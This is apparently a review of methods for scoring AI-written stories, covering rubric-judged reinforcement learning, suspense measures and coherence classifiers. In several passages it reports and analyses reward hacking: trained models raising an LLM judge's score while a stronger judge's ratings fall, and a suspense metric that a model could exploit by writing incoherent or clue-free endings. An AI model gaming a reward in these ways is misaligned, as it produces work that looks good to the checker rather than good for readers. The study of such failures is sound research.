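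Two studies of medical and scientific questions show why that matters. In both, the reward was a judge's score for each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and 16 answers per question, much as Liu and colleagues did. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger judge graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. It then declined while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. Training until the reward levelled off would have missed the best model. Leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it.

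Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with a weak training judge, whose reward never indicated when to stop training. They also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of when a panel of three stronger judges gave its highest scores.

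Evaluating the entire test set cost about $3, so regular checks of the story models with Gemini would have been affordable. They would have shown whether quality peaked before the stage reward did.

Using a separate judge for evaluation avoids the flaw in Brahman and Chaturvedi's arc accuracy, where the classifier that gave the reward also measured the result. If Qwen had learned to exploit a quirk of Selene's, Gemini might not share it. But an evaluation that uses the same criteria will still miss whatever those criteria leave out, even with a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this with a strong training judge on medical questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it the same judges preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

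About 90% of the weight in those rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a warning. The stage score has the same bias, because it rewards a story for containing a disruption or an attempt but doesn't penalize contradictions. Gemini's separate ratings for logic made the problem visible in the stories.

### Who read the stories

Four of the paper's authors made all the human judgments. Three annotated the 200 endings, and the fourth made all 50 preference choices. The fourth had taken no part in the earlier annotation and didn't know which model wrote which ending. But endings copied from the original story are easy to recognise, so an author who knew what the two methods tended to produce could often have guessed which model wrote an ending.

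Liu and colleagues argue that more annotators would be unlikely to overturn their findings, because this would require readers to agree about stories or to rate the models above human writers. Their argument doesn't address the most important question about the reward, whether readers prefer stories from the model trained with it to those from the untrained model. The preference test compared the stage reward only with imitation training, which often brought back endings that no longer made sense.

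The evidence of improvement over the untrained models therefore comes from Gemini's ratings. Its ratings for logic correlated at only 0.34 with the annotators' median, and those annotators had read endings by people and untrained models. Nobody checked how well Gemini agrees with readers across the full set of stories by trained models, which had been trained to score well with another LLM judge. A blind comparison of the stage-trained and untrained models by outside readers, using perhaps a few hundred pairs, would largely settle whether the training improved the stories.

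## Measuring and steering suspense

A story can have all five of Todorov's stages and still bore readers who guess the ending halfway through. Two systems from 2026 try to measure what readers expect or feel as they read. One counts how often a language model fails to predict the ending. The other tries to make suspense rise and fall as it does in human-written stories.

Both build on earlier attempts to model suspense. In *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, Wilmot and Keller (2020) had a language model consider possible next sentences at each point in a story. They estimated how much each sentence would change the state of the story and averaged these changes, giving more weight to likelier sentences. By this measure, suspense is high when a big change is probably near, as at match point in tennis. On 100 test stories, the measure's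 correlation with readers' judgments was 0.71, the same as the correlation between readers. But readers' suspense curves mostly rose and then levelled off near the end, so any measure that tended to rise might have done fairly well. Wilmot and Keller didn't compare theirs with such a measure. They also suspected that the model was picking up wording that accompanies dramatic events.

*Do Language Models Agree with Human Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* (Matlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated four psychology experiments with language models in place of readers. The models could tell whether a passage was meant to be suspenseful but not how suspenseful people found it. After altering the texts to see where the models' judgments differed from people's, Matlin and colleagues concluded that models do not process suspense the way readers do.

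### Counting wrong guesses

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures suspense by how often a language model fails to predict a story's ending, rather than by asking a model how suspenseful the story is. In its metric, 100-Endings, Qwen3-32B predicts the ending 100 separate times after nearly every sentence, using only the text so far. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then answers yes or no to whether each prediction matches the real continuation. The share of "no" answers, called the no-rate, serves as a proxy for tension at that point. A story's score is its mean no-rate between 10% and 99% of the way through the text.

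Suppose the program judges a longer version of Mara's story at nine points. Halfway through, the neighbour mentions the shed, and in most predictions the key now opens it. Then the landlord says the shed was pulled down years ago, which later turns out to be false.

| Share of story read | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses out of 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 20 |

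The mean no-rate is 0.67. The late-stage no-rate averages only the points where at least 80% of the story has appeared, which gives (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.30. A low value means the ending has become obvious before it arrives.

The inflection rate is the share of points at which the curve sharply reverses direction. The program scales the curve to fit a square, draws lines from each point to its two neighbours, and counts the point if the lines meet at 60 degrees or less. Without the smoothing that the real metric applies first, Mara's curve turns this sharply at 50% and 60%, so its inflection rate is 2/9, or 0.22. Sui and colleagues treat the rate as a secondary measure because it tends to be higher when the program judges more points.

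### Magazine stories and model stories

In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a widely used benchmark, an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4) scores stories against a rubric of 22 criteria. Sui and colleagues applied both the rubric and 100-Endings to short stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur fiction, and stories by the top ten models on the EQ-Bench leaderboard.

| | Rubric score | Mean no-rate | Late-stage no-rate | Inflection rate |
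|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 0.200 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 0.128 |
| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 0.166 |
| Ten leading models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 0.106 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored between 82 and 84 on the rubric, above the professional writers. 100-Endings ranks the models below both the professionals and the amateurs.

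Sui and colleagues attribute the rubric's ranking to its lack of a criterion for tension, but that can't be the whole explanation. Eight of the criteria are closely related to tension, including reader engagement and (scored in reverse) unsurprising writing, and on those eight alone the models still outscored the magazine, 80.8 to 78.4. The rubric's ranking is also less certain than it appears, because the magazine's average comes from 53 stories and has a margin of error of about three points.

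Story length affects the comparison more than the headline figures show. The models' stories averaged 1,367 words and the magazine's 3,365. After adjusting for word count, Sui and colleagues still found the models' mean no-rate about 0.10 lower. They did not adjust the late-stage figures, where the gap looks widest, but they reported them by length. Among stories of roughly 1,070 to 1,790 words, the magazine's scored 0.325 and the models' 0.222. Weighting the gap in each length band by the number of model stories in it reduces the overall difference from 0.39 to about 0.16. That estimate is rough because the shortest band has only six magazine stories, but it suggests that more than half of the late-stage gap comes from comparing long stories with short ones.

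### Does professional fiction have to come first?

Sui and colleagues use the expected ranking, with the magazine's stories above the models', as evidence for their metric. The models wrote each story in a single attempt, whereas the magazine's authors typically revise for months and its editors choose among many submissions. Sui and colleagues argue that it is implausible that the models' stories are better, so a score that ranks them higher must be missing something. They cite several studies with human readers in support.

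The premise is reasonable, but a metric can satisfy it without measuring tension. Word count, for example, ranks all four groups in the same order as the late-stage no-rate, with the magazine first and the models last. Also, if a metric is considered correct because it ranks professionals above models, it can't later be used to find out whether a model has caught up.

The ranking is also a poor guide to individual stories. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", which appeared in *The New Yorker*, has a mean no-rate of 0.403, well below the average model story. Sui and colleagues explain that its plot is minimal and point to its high inflection rate of 0.339. They think well enough of the story to use it as a structural template for generating others, so even in their judgment, a low mean no-rate evidently doesn't make a story bad.

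Part of the magazine's lead may come from literary fiction's convention of ending on a small gesture. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a guest home through the snow, and they part at her door without starting an affair. Readers wonder what will happen, so the high no-rate seems right here. But predictions that name a definite event will be wrong for any story that ends this way, whether or not readers felt suspense.

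Models may also find one another's habits easier to predict than people do. Sui and colleagues use Qwen only for evaluation, which stops it from judging its own stories but doesn't remove habits that models share. A small test in Underwood's *can language models predict the next twist in a story* (2024) supports the basic idea of using a model's predictions. Underwood read 51 passages from two unfamiliar novels and predicted what would come next. These predictions tended to go wrong in the same places as a model's (correlation 0.41). But people wrote both novels, so the test doesn't settle how predictable readers find models' stories.

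### What the annotators were asked

Sui and colleagues had five humanities scholars rate the tension of six model-written stories from 1 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the no-rate, but with only six stories this could easily be chance (p = 0.16), as the paper acknowledges. The average ratings and the no-rate put 11 of the 15 pairs of stories in the same order. The story with the highest no-rate (0.865) got an average rating of 2.6, barely more than the 2.4 for the story with the lowest (0.449).

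The annotation instructions nearly described the metric. Annotators were told to consider whether the story had kept them uncertain about how it would end, and the rating scale described weak stories as "largely predictable". Agreement between the metric and the ratings therefore suggests that Qwen and readers find similar stories predictable, but it doesn't show that unpredictability makes a story tense.

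There is some evidence that it isn't. In *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, Xie and Riedl (2024) generated stories in which a hero's plans keep failing, on the theory that readers feel suspense as the hero runs out of ways to escape. Readers reported slightly more suspense when the story revealed in advance why a plan would fail than when it explained the failure afterwards. *Romeo and Juliet*, an example Wilmot and Keller discuss, announces the lovers' deaths at the start, so 100-Endings would presumably give it a low score.

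Sui and colleagues also tested Qwen, the model that marks the predictions. Three of the scholars judged 600 predicted endings, with two scholars for each. Where both gave the same answer, Qwen matched it 68.3% of the time. The paper compares this with the scholars' 70.5% agreement with each other, but that figure covers all the endings, including those they disagreed about. Over all the endings, Qwen agreed with an individual scholar about 63% of the time. It did worst late in the stories, where the scholars agreed with each other most.

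Some of the disagreement may come from different instructions. The scholars had to reject a prediction unless its central event happened. Qwen's prompt let it accept predictions with similar types of events or a matching emotional arc, although the paper's main text describes this standard as strict. Neither test included human-written fiction, so nobody has checked the comparison with *The New Yorker* against readers' judgments.

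### Planning for tension, and faking it

Sui and colleagues then tried to make the models' stories more tense without training the models. In their method, a model first extracts seven key scenes from an admired short story and notes the technique behind each. It then adapts the scenes into a detailed plan for a new story, including what each scene reveals, what it holds back and how it raises the stakes. Finally, it writes the story from the plan.

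On 32 prompts, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean no-rate from 0.606 to 0.749 and its late-stage no-rate from 0.137 to 0.340. The late-stage no-rate also rose significantly for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rubric scores didn't change significantly for any of the three models. Skipping the admired story made no detectable difference, so the benefit seems to come from the detailed plan.

No readers compared planned and unplanned versions of the same story. In the six-story sample, Sui and colleagues estimated how the result would change if the scholars' verdicts replaced Qwen's. The planned stories' no-rate was 0.02 higher than the unplanned stories' with Qwen's verdicts, but 0.095 lower with the scholars'. The sample is too small to show that the improvement is false, but the reversal is a reason for caution.

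One prompt asks for a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. In Sonnet's unplanned version, the owner invites him into the back room for tea, their attraction becomes clear, and the no-rate drops to 0.29. In the planned version, they part without acknowledging their attraction, and the story ends with the owner correcting a mistake in her ledger. The no-rate stays above 0.85 for the first 85% of the story. Sui and colleagues think the mistake also stands for the romance that never happened. It may, but a ledger correction would be hard to predict even without that meaning.

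They acknowledge that an incoherent story is also unpredictable, and they recommend using the metric alongside other measures of quality. The metric would be very easy to exploit as a training reward. If Mara's story ended with "In Leeds, the council repaints a bus shelter", nearly every prediction would be wrong at every point, so the story would score close to 1, far above the average for *The New Yorker*.

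The emotion and stage rewards depended little on whether events followed from one another. Rewarding the no-rate would discourage such connections, because setting up an ending usually makes it easier to guess. A model trained on this reward could raise its score by removing clues to the ending.

Readers can tell a good surprise from nonsense. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) gave raters a five-point scale for surprise that puts both obvious and senseless endings at the bottom. The top score goes to an ending that surprises the reader even though the story contained enough clues to predict it. The no-rate measures the surprise but not whether the story contained those clues.

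Another safeguard is to aim for the level found in good human stories and penalise scores above it as well as below it. Mara's story would then lose points because the bus shelter is too unpredictable. Li and colleagues take this approach with suspense and humour.

### Steering towards human levels of suspense

Their system writes a story one segment at a time, using three models:

- The measuring model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the story so far and rates its suspense from 0 to 100.
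- The steering model, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, predicts what the rating would be after the next segment if the story developed like a human-written one.
- The writer, either GPT-5.5 or an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-27B, sees that prediction and writes six candidates for the next segment.

The measuring model rates all six candidates, and the program keeps the one closest to the prediction. Suppose the suspense in Mara's story is rated 55 and the steering model predicts 40. If the candidates get 71, 64, 58, 52, 47 and 43, the program keeps the one rated 43, even if the first is more exciting.

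The steering model learned from human-written texts that GPT-5.4-mini had rated. These were short stories, mostly fables, for suspense and transcripts of stand-up comedy for humour. One comedy example, about a new method of teaching arithmetic, shows why maximizing humour in every segment would be the wrong target. The untrained writer puts a punchline in both segments it adds, while the human comedian and the steered writer each use one segment to set up the joke in the next.

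Li and colleagues tested the system by having it write ten continuations for each opening of a human-written text. They compared each continuation's ratings with the original's and took the average error of the closest one. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, rated coherence from 1 to 5. The table gives the results with Qwen as the writer.

| | Suspense error | Suspense coherence | Humour error | Humour coherence |
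|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer | 8.30 | 3.90 | 8.97 | 3.68 |
| Writer fine-tuned on human texts | 5.50 | 3.34 | 7.94 | 2.59 |
| SWAG | 16.10 | 3.59 | 11.79 | 3.52 |
| Steered writer | 7.32 | 3.75 | 6.98 | 3.59 |

Steering reduced the error by 12% for suspense and 22% for humour. With GPT-5.5 as the writer, the reductions were 14% and 35%, and coherence hardly changed. Telling the writers to let suspense or humour vary naturally brought no significant improvement.

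Fine-tuning Qwen on the human texts brought its suspense closer to the human level than steering did, but its coherence fell by 14% for suspense and 30% for humour. Some of the coherence drop for humour may come from imitating the human comedians accurately, since the judge gave them only 3.41 for coherence, but the fine-tuned model still scored far below them. Leaving the writing model unchanged and training a separate model to set the target avoided most of this loss. Similarly, readers preferred KG-DQN's stories when it chose among sentences from the untrained GPT-2.

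SWAG, an earlier system that Li and colleagues rebuilt with newer models, chooses a writing instruction for each segment from a fixed list. It learns partly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. With Qwen as the writer, SWAG's suspense error was nearly double that of the untrained writer. Leaving out the DPO stage reduced the error from 16.10 to 9.94. Li and colleagues suggest that DPO over-optimises instruction-following at the expense of natural progression. The choice of preferences may also have contributed. SWAG's original developers had to rebalance their training data because GPT-4 chose "add suspense" disproportionately often, and a model that keeps adding suspense will not match the quieter parts of a human story.

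### Selecting and evaluating with the same model

The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled the training texts, chose among the six candidates and measured the final error. Brahman and Chaturvedi's emotion classifier had a similar problem, although here the writer is never trained on the score. Suppose the target is 45 and readers would rate all six candidates 60. If GPT-5.4-mini's ratings vary by about ten points in either direction, one candidate may get a 49. The program would keep it and record an error of 4, but readers would still find it 15 points too suspenseful.

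Selection accounted for most of the improvement in suspense. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.5, the error fell from 7.3 to 6.5 when the program chose among six candidates but the writer never saw the target. Showing the writer the target lowered the error further, to 6.1, but this drop could be due to chance. For humour, the error fell from 14.9 to 11.5 with selection alone and to 9.7 when the writer saw the target, so the target clearly helped there.

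The measuring model detects large differences fairly well. Its ratings correlated with the average ratings of ten readers at 0.87 for suspense and 0.83 for humour. Li and colleagues also showed readers pairs of continuations whose ratings differed by more than 20 points and asked which was closer to the human-written version in suspense or humour. The majority agreed with the measuring model on 94 of 114 suspense pairs and 91 of 126 humour pairs. But when ratings differed by less than about 10 points, they were little help in predicting which text readers would find more suspenseful or funnier. Steering reduced the average error by only about one point for suspense and two to five for humour. Averaging over hundreds of texts can detect differences that small, but only if selection hasn't favoured the measuring model's mistakes.

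Human raters checked a small sample directly, scoring eight openings for suspense and eight for humour. On a nine-point scale, the steered writer's error for suspense was 1.10, compared with 0.92 for the untrained writer. For humour, the steered writer's error was 0.95 and the untrained writer's was 1.44. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the ratings don't confirm the improvement in suspense and give only weak support for the one in humour.

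Li and colleagues did not test which method's stories readers preferred, because readers disagree so much that a reliable test would have needed too many of them. Their results therefore don't show whether being closer to the human ratings makes a story better. When GPT-5.5 wrote the suspense stories, SWAG's were the furthest from the human ratings, but the LLM judge rated them the most engaging, at 3.26 compared with 3.11 for the steered stories.

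## Coherence scores learned from damaged stories

The no-rate doesn't distinguish a good surprise from nonsense, so it would be natural to pair it with a coherence score. But nobody has written a rule for coherence that a program could check the way it checks for a marriage or a discovery.

Around 2020, researchers tried to learn a coherence score from human-written stories, which are plentiful and mostly coherent. A program makes damaged copies of the stories, for instance by shuffling their sentences, and a classifier learns to tell the copies from the originals. The coherence score of a new story is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is undamaged. This method needs no human ratings and no reference story. Older metrics such as BLEU do need a reference. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a human-written one, so it gives low scores to good stories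 that differ from the reference.

### Four kinds of damage

Guan and Huang (2020), in *UNION*, began by finding out what was wrong with the stories that GPT-2 and similar models wrote. Annotators labelled the faults in 381 poor stories. They found conflicting logic in 68% of them, unrelated events or objects in 56% and repetition in 44%. Guan and Huang then chose four kinds of damage that imitate these faults:

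| Damage | What the program does | Applied to Mara's story |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeats up to four words, or puts a copy of a sentence in place of the next one | "She tries it on every door on every door in the house." |
| Substitution | Replaces 15% of the keywords with opposites or random words, or brings in a sentence from another story | "The key locks the shed." |
| Reordering | Shuffles the sentences | The key unlocks the shed before the neighbour mentions it. |
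| Negation | Adds or removes "not" | "The key does not unlock the shed." |

Half of the damaged copies contain one kind of damage and the rest contain two to four.

The classifier is BERT, a language model from Google that reads a whole text at once. Training minimises

L = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) + 0.1 L_R

where y is 1 for an intact story and 0 for a damaged one, ŷ is the classifier's score, and L_R measures how badly it reconstructs the original wording from the damaged copy. The last term makes the classifier learn where the damage is as well as whether there is any.

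Guan and Huang tested UNION on 400 five-sentence stories by several models. Seven people judged whether each story was reasonable. UNION's rank correlation with their average judgment was 0.46, compared with 0.24 for the next best metric and 0.03 for BLEU. When UNION was trained on a different collection, with longer stories, the correlation dropped to 0.25.

### A senseless story with no damage

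The classifier learns about the faults that the program can plant. Here is a version of Mara's story with a different fault:

> Mara finds a brass key in her late grandmother's coat. She tries it on every door in the house. It fits none of them, so she phones her grandmother to ask about it. Her grandmother tells her to try the shed. The key unlocks the shed, and Mara finds a half-built boat inside.

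This story makes no sense only because "late" in the first sentence means that the grandmother is dead. Each sentence follows from the one before, nothing is repeated, out of order or borrowed from another story, and no "not" is missing.

UNION made mistakes of this sort. In one generated story, a well-off lawyer has no college degree, feels like a fraud and decides to major in philosophy. UNION scored it 1.00, though only one of seven annotators found it reasonable. It also gave 1.00 to a story in which a girl asks her mother for help with her homework and then says she needs a dog.

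UNION also makes the opposite mistake. It gave 0.00 to a story that six of the seven annotators accepted, in which a woman burns herself on a coffee pot and becomes more careful. Guan and Huang suspect that some of the training labels cause this. Swapping two sentences often leaves a story sensible, but the classifier is still trained to treat the result as damaged.

### Damaging the outline instead

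Damaging a story's text also tends to produce sentences that are odd in a way that language models' own mistakes usually aren't, such as "The key locks the shed, and Mara loses a half-built boat inside." In *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore damaged the story's outline instead and had a language model, BART, write a new story from it.

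For five-sentence stories, the outline is a few keywords per sentence. The program repeats keywords, inserts their opposites or keywords from elsewhere, or reverses events that have a natural order, such as working and getting paid. BART then writes fluent sentences from the altered outline. In one example, a girl named Jenny goes fishing and catches nothing. In the altered story, somebody offers to buy Jenny some fish, but "she brought her worms and a chair and decided to play with them."

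BART generates six damaged versions of each original story, and adversarial filtering then keeps the three that a classifier scores as most like human writing. This should stop the final classifier from relying on obvious signs of machine authorship.

The table shows rank correlations with the average of five people's ratings. "Newer classifier" means RoBERTa for the short stories and Longformer, which accepts longer texts, for the others.

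| | Five-sentence stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| UNION | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Newer classifier, UNION's kinds of damage | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Newer classifier, damaged outlines | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Newer classifier, damaged outlines with filtering | 0.56 | 0.74 |

On the short stories, most of the improvement over UNION came from the newer classifier. Changing how the stories were damaged raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.56. On the longer stories, that change made a big difference.

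The correlation of 0.74 is less impressive, however, because half of the test stories were written by humans and half by GPT-2, which was poor at long stories. The classifier had learned from human-written originals and machine-written fakes, so it could have done well largely by recognising who wrote each story. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be high because people and programs could easily spot GPT-2's long stories. A reward based on authorship would be of little use for judging coherence in training, because the model being trained writes all the stories.

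### What the classifiers detect

*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this kind of metric. One part has 2,000 stories by five models, with five ratings per story. UNION was the best metric overall, with correlations with the ratings of 0.41 for five-sentence stories and 0.33 for longer ones. But among stories by a single model, its correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 for short stories and from 0.02 to 0.15 for long ones. Much of what UNION detects is apparently the difference between better and worse models.

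The other part consists of human-written stories with one kind of fault added at a time. The table shows how strongly UNION's score correlated with whether a story had the fault. The changes in the last row are harmless, so a good coherence metric would have a correlation close to zero there.

| Change to the story | Five-sentence stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sentence | 0.55 | 0.23 |
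| Violation of common sense | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Contradiction, by negation or opposites | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated words or sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Events in the wrong order | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Typing errors in under 2% of words | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that metrics of this period could detect faults in words and sentences but did poorly at detecting discourse-level incoherence, where the fault lies in how sentences relate to one another.

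UNION was trained on stories with shuffled sentences and added negations, yet it still did badly on reversed causes and, in short stories, on contradictions. Faults missing from the training data therefore don't fully explain its failures. BERT could apparently lower its training loss by learning the easy signs of damage without learning much about cause and effect.

Neither Guan and Huang nor Ghazarian and colleagues trained a story-writing model on their scores. But this table suggests that a model trained on UNION would have been rewarded strongly for spelling correctly and avoiding repetition, and hardly at all for putting causes before effects.

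### Ranking systems and ranking stories

A metric can look excellent or poor depending on whether it ranks systems or individual stories. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, tested 72 automatic metrics on both tasks. Their dataset, HANNA, has 96 prompts, each with a human-written story and stories by ten systems. Three people rated every story from 1 to 5 on coherence and five other criteria.

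For the story-level correlation, Chhun and colleagues correlated each metric with the human ratings across the ten machine-written stories for each prompt, then averaged the results over all 96 prompts. For the system-level correlation, they averaged each system's metric scores and human ratings over all its stories, then correlated the averages across the ten systems. For coherence, the best system-level correlation was 0.88 and the best story-level correlation was 0.38, which came from a simple count of repeated three-word sequences.

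Averaging explains most of the gap. Suppose ten systems differ in true coherence with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the spread in HANNA, and that all the stories by one system are equally good. Suppose also that a metric's error on each story has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation for single stories is then

0.3 / √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 0.29

Averaging over 100 stories shrinks the error to 0.1, so the correlation for systems is

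0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.95

The metric makes large errors on individual stories, but they mostly cancel out when a researcher uses it to compare systems.

A single outlier can also inflate a system-level correlation when there are only ten systems, as in HANNA. One system, HINT, averaged 2.38 for coherence, while the other nine averaged between 2.86 and 3.31. Any metric that penalizes whatever was wrong with HINT will get a higher correlation as a result.

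For a reward, Chhun and colleagues regard the story-level figure as the relevant one. GRPO, for example, has to decide which of several stories for the same prompt to encourage. If scores and ratings are normally distributed with correlation r, the metric agrees with the ratings about which of two stories is better with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 84% for a correlation of 0.88 but only 62% for 0.38. Even 0.38 is generous, because it comes from comparing stories by ten different systems. Among long stories by a single model, UNION's best correlation is 0.15, which gives 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

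The errors of a real metric are systematic. If UNION gives high scores to fluent stories that contradict themselves, it does so every time, and a model can learn to write such stories. A reward with purely random errors could still work, because training averages over thousands of stories and the errors would only slow it down.

### How far readers agree

Errors in the human ratings limit how well any metric can appear to do. In HANNA, the average of three coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.29, meaning that about 29% of the variation in these averages came from real differences between stories rather than differences between raters. Even a perfect measure of coherence would be expected to correlate with these averages at only about 0.54, the square root of their reliability.

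The best story-level correlation, 0.38, is therefore closer to the ceiling than it looks. The confidence interval for the reliability runs from 0.10 to 0.48, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.69.

More raters would make the ratings more reliable, but few studies of generated stories can afford enough of them. By the standard formula for combining ratings, a reliability of 0.29 for three raters implies about 0.12 for one, so reaching 0.8 would take roughly 30 raters per story.

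Other studies report much better agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, OpenMEVA's raters reached 0.77 for short stories and 0.71 for long ones. But Guan and colleagues had rejected 39% of the submissions for short stories and 75% for long ones, because the rater gave a human-written story fewer than four points or a deliberately damaged one more than two. This rule removes careless raters, but also careful ones who disliked a human-written story. Guan and colleagues also told raters to deduct points for listed faults, which makes agreement easier.

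Agreement also depends on how much the stories differ. The stories a model writes before and after a little training may be close in quality, so raters would probably agree about them even less than HANNA's raters did.

### Asking readers what happened

People may disagree about how coherent a story is partly because they understand "coherent" differently. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (Castricato, Frazier et al., 2021) avoids the word by asking readers yes-or-no questions about the story. The "fabula" is the full chain of events that a reader infers from the telling. Readers of a coherent story should infer much the same events and give the same answers, but they have to guess if the story is incoherent.

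For each question, let p be the share of readers who answer yes. The disagreement is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when readers split evenly. If nine out of ten readers of Mara's story say that the grandmother knew about the boat, the entropy is 0.47. The story's score is the average over its questions, and lower is better. One version of the score uses questions about how events lead to one another, and the other uses questions about facts, such as whether a character is tall.

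Castricato and colleagues tested each version on nine short texts and damaged copies of them. They made the copies by shuffling plot points for the first version and by having people replace adjectives and adverbs with their opposites for the second. The tests had 180 participants in all, and the damaged copies had higher average entropy in both. The paper gives no significance tests, on the grounds that they are undefined for entropies. A permutation test on the stories' scores would have worked, and would have been useful with only nine stories per test.

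A more basic problem is that the method rewards agreement, whatever readers agree on. One of the question templates asks whether an event contradicts an earlier one. Every attentive reader would say that Mara's phone call to her dead grandmother does, so the entropy would be zero and the question would count as evidence of coherence. A story that leaves its ending open on purpose would score worse, because readers would disagree about it. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the questions. Checking the answers as well as the agreement would stop the method from counting an obvious contradiction as coherence.

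The method also needs new questions and a new group of readers for each story, so it could check a trained model but couldn't supply rewards during training.

### Rewarding events that help rebuild a human story

*Narrative Order Aware Story Generation via Bidirectional Pretraining Model* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that can write flashbacks and gets its training signal from human-written stories. One model writes an outline of events, following instructions about whether each event happens before or after the next, and a second model turns the outline into a story.

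Despite the paper's title, the reward doesn't score the order of events. The outline model learns about order beforehand, by filling in missing events and predicting which of two events came first. The reward measures how well the outline lets the second model predict the original human story. If the outline for Mara's story leaves out the neighbour, the sentence about the neighbour becomes hard to predict and its loss goes up. The reward for event i is

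rᵢ = −Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Lⱼ

where Lⱼ is the loss on sentence j and Tᵢⱼ is the part of the event's weight that goes to that sentence. A method called optimal transport sets these weights so that events are matched with sentences close to them in meaning. An event with weights of 0.15 and 0.05 on two sentences with losses of 20 and 40 gets −(3 + 2) = −5. One event can therefore get credit for several sentences.

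For the human evaluation, Lu and colleagues took 100 five-sentence stories with flashbacks and had five people assess each system's version.

| | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Pairs of events in the requested order |
|---|---|---|
| Neither order training nor reward | 2.40 | 90.0% |
| Reward only | 3.43 | 91.5% |
| Order training and reward | 4.11 | 95.8% |
| ChatGPT | 4.40 | 74.5% |

The reward alone raised coherence by a full point but had little effect on the order of events, which improved mainly with the order training. An earlier system, which based its reward on the loss for the whole story, scored 2.92 for coherence. It also differed in other ways, so the ratings don't show how much optimal transport added.

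This reward is harder to exploit than a verb count because a nonsensical outline is unlikely to help a model predict a sensible story. But it shares a weakness with BLEU that UNION was meant to avoid. A good outline for a different story gets a low reward, so the outline model learns to reproduce one particular plot. ChatGPT, which had none of this training, got the highest coherence rating, although it often didn't follow the requested order.

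### Planting plot holes

The classifiers from 2020 and 2021 are now mostly of historical interest. They learned to detect the mistakes of GPT-2 and its contemporaries, and LLM judges and preference-trained reward models have since replaced them for most uses. Damaging human stories is still useful, though, because it produces stories with a known fault, so researchers can check whether a program finds a planted contradiction without relying on anyone's rating of coherence.

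*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) plants plot holes in stories. A language model picks a moderately important fact from the first act and rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. The program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In Mara's case, the first act might say that her grandmother is dead, and the rest might come from a version in which she is alive. This damage resembles the phone call much more closely than anything in UNION's training does. At least three people checked each planted error, and about 70% of the errors passed.

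The resulting benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 stories with a planted error and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words. The table shows how often a model correctly classified a story as having an error or not, and its score when it also had to identify sentences involved in the contradiction.

| | Short: error or not | Short: error located | Long: error or not | Long: error located |
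|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The human readers were nine English students, and most of their mistakes came from overlooking details. The models more often flagged errors that weren't there, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction or magic in a fairy tale as a mistake.

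On the long stories, even the best model barely did better than always answering "no error". A contradiction involves at least two places in the text, and a story 3.7 times as long has nearly 14 times as many pairs of sentences to compare. Letting the models reason for longer mostly didn't help. These models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are a baseline and are weak evidence of what current models can find.

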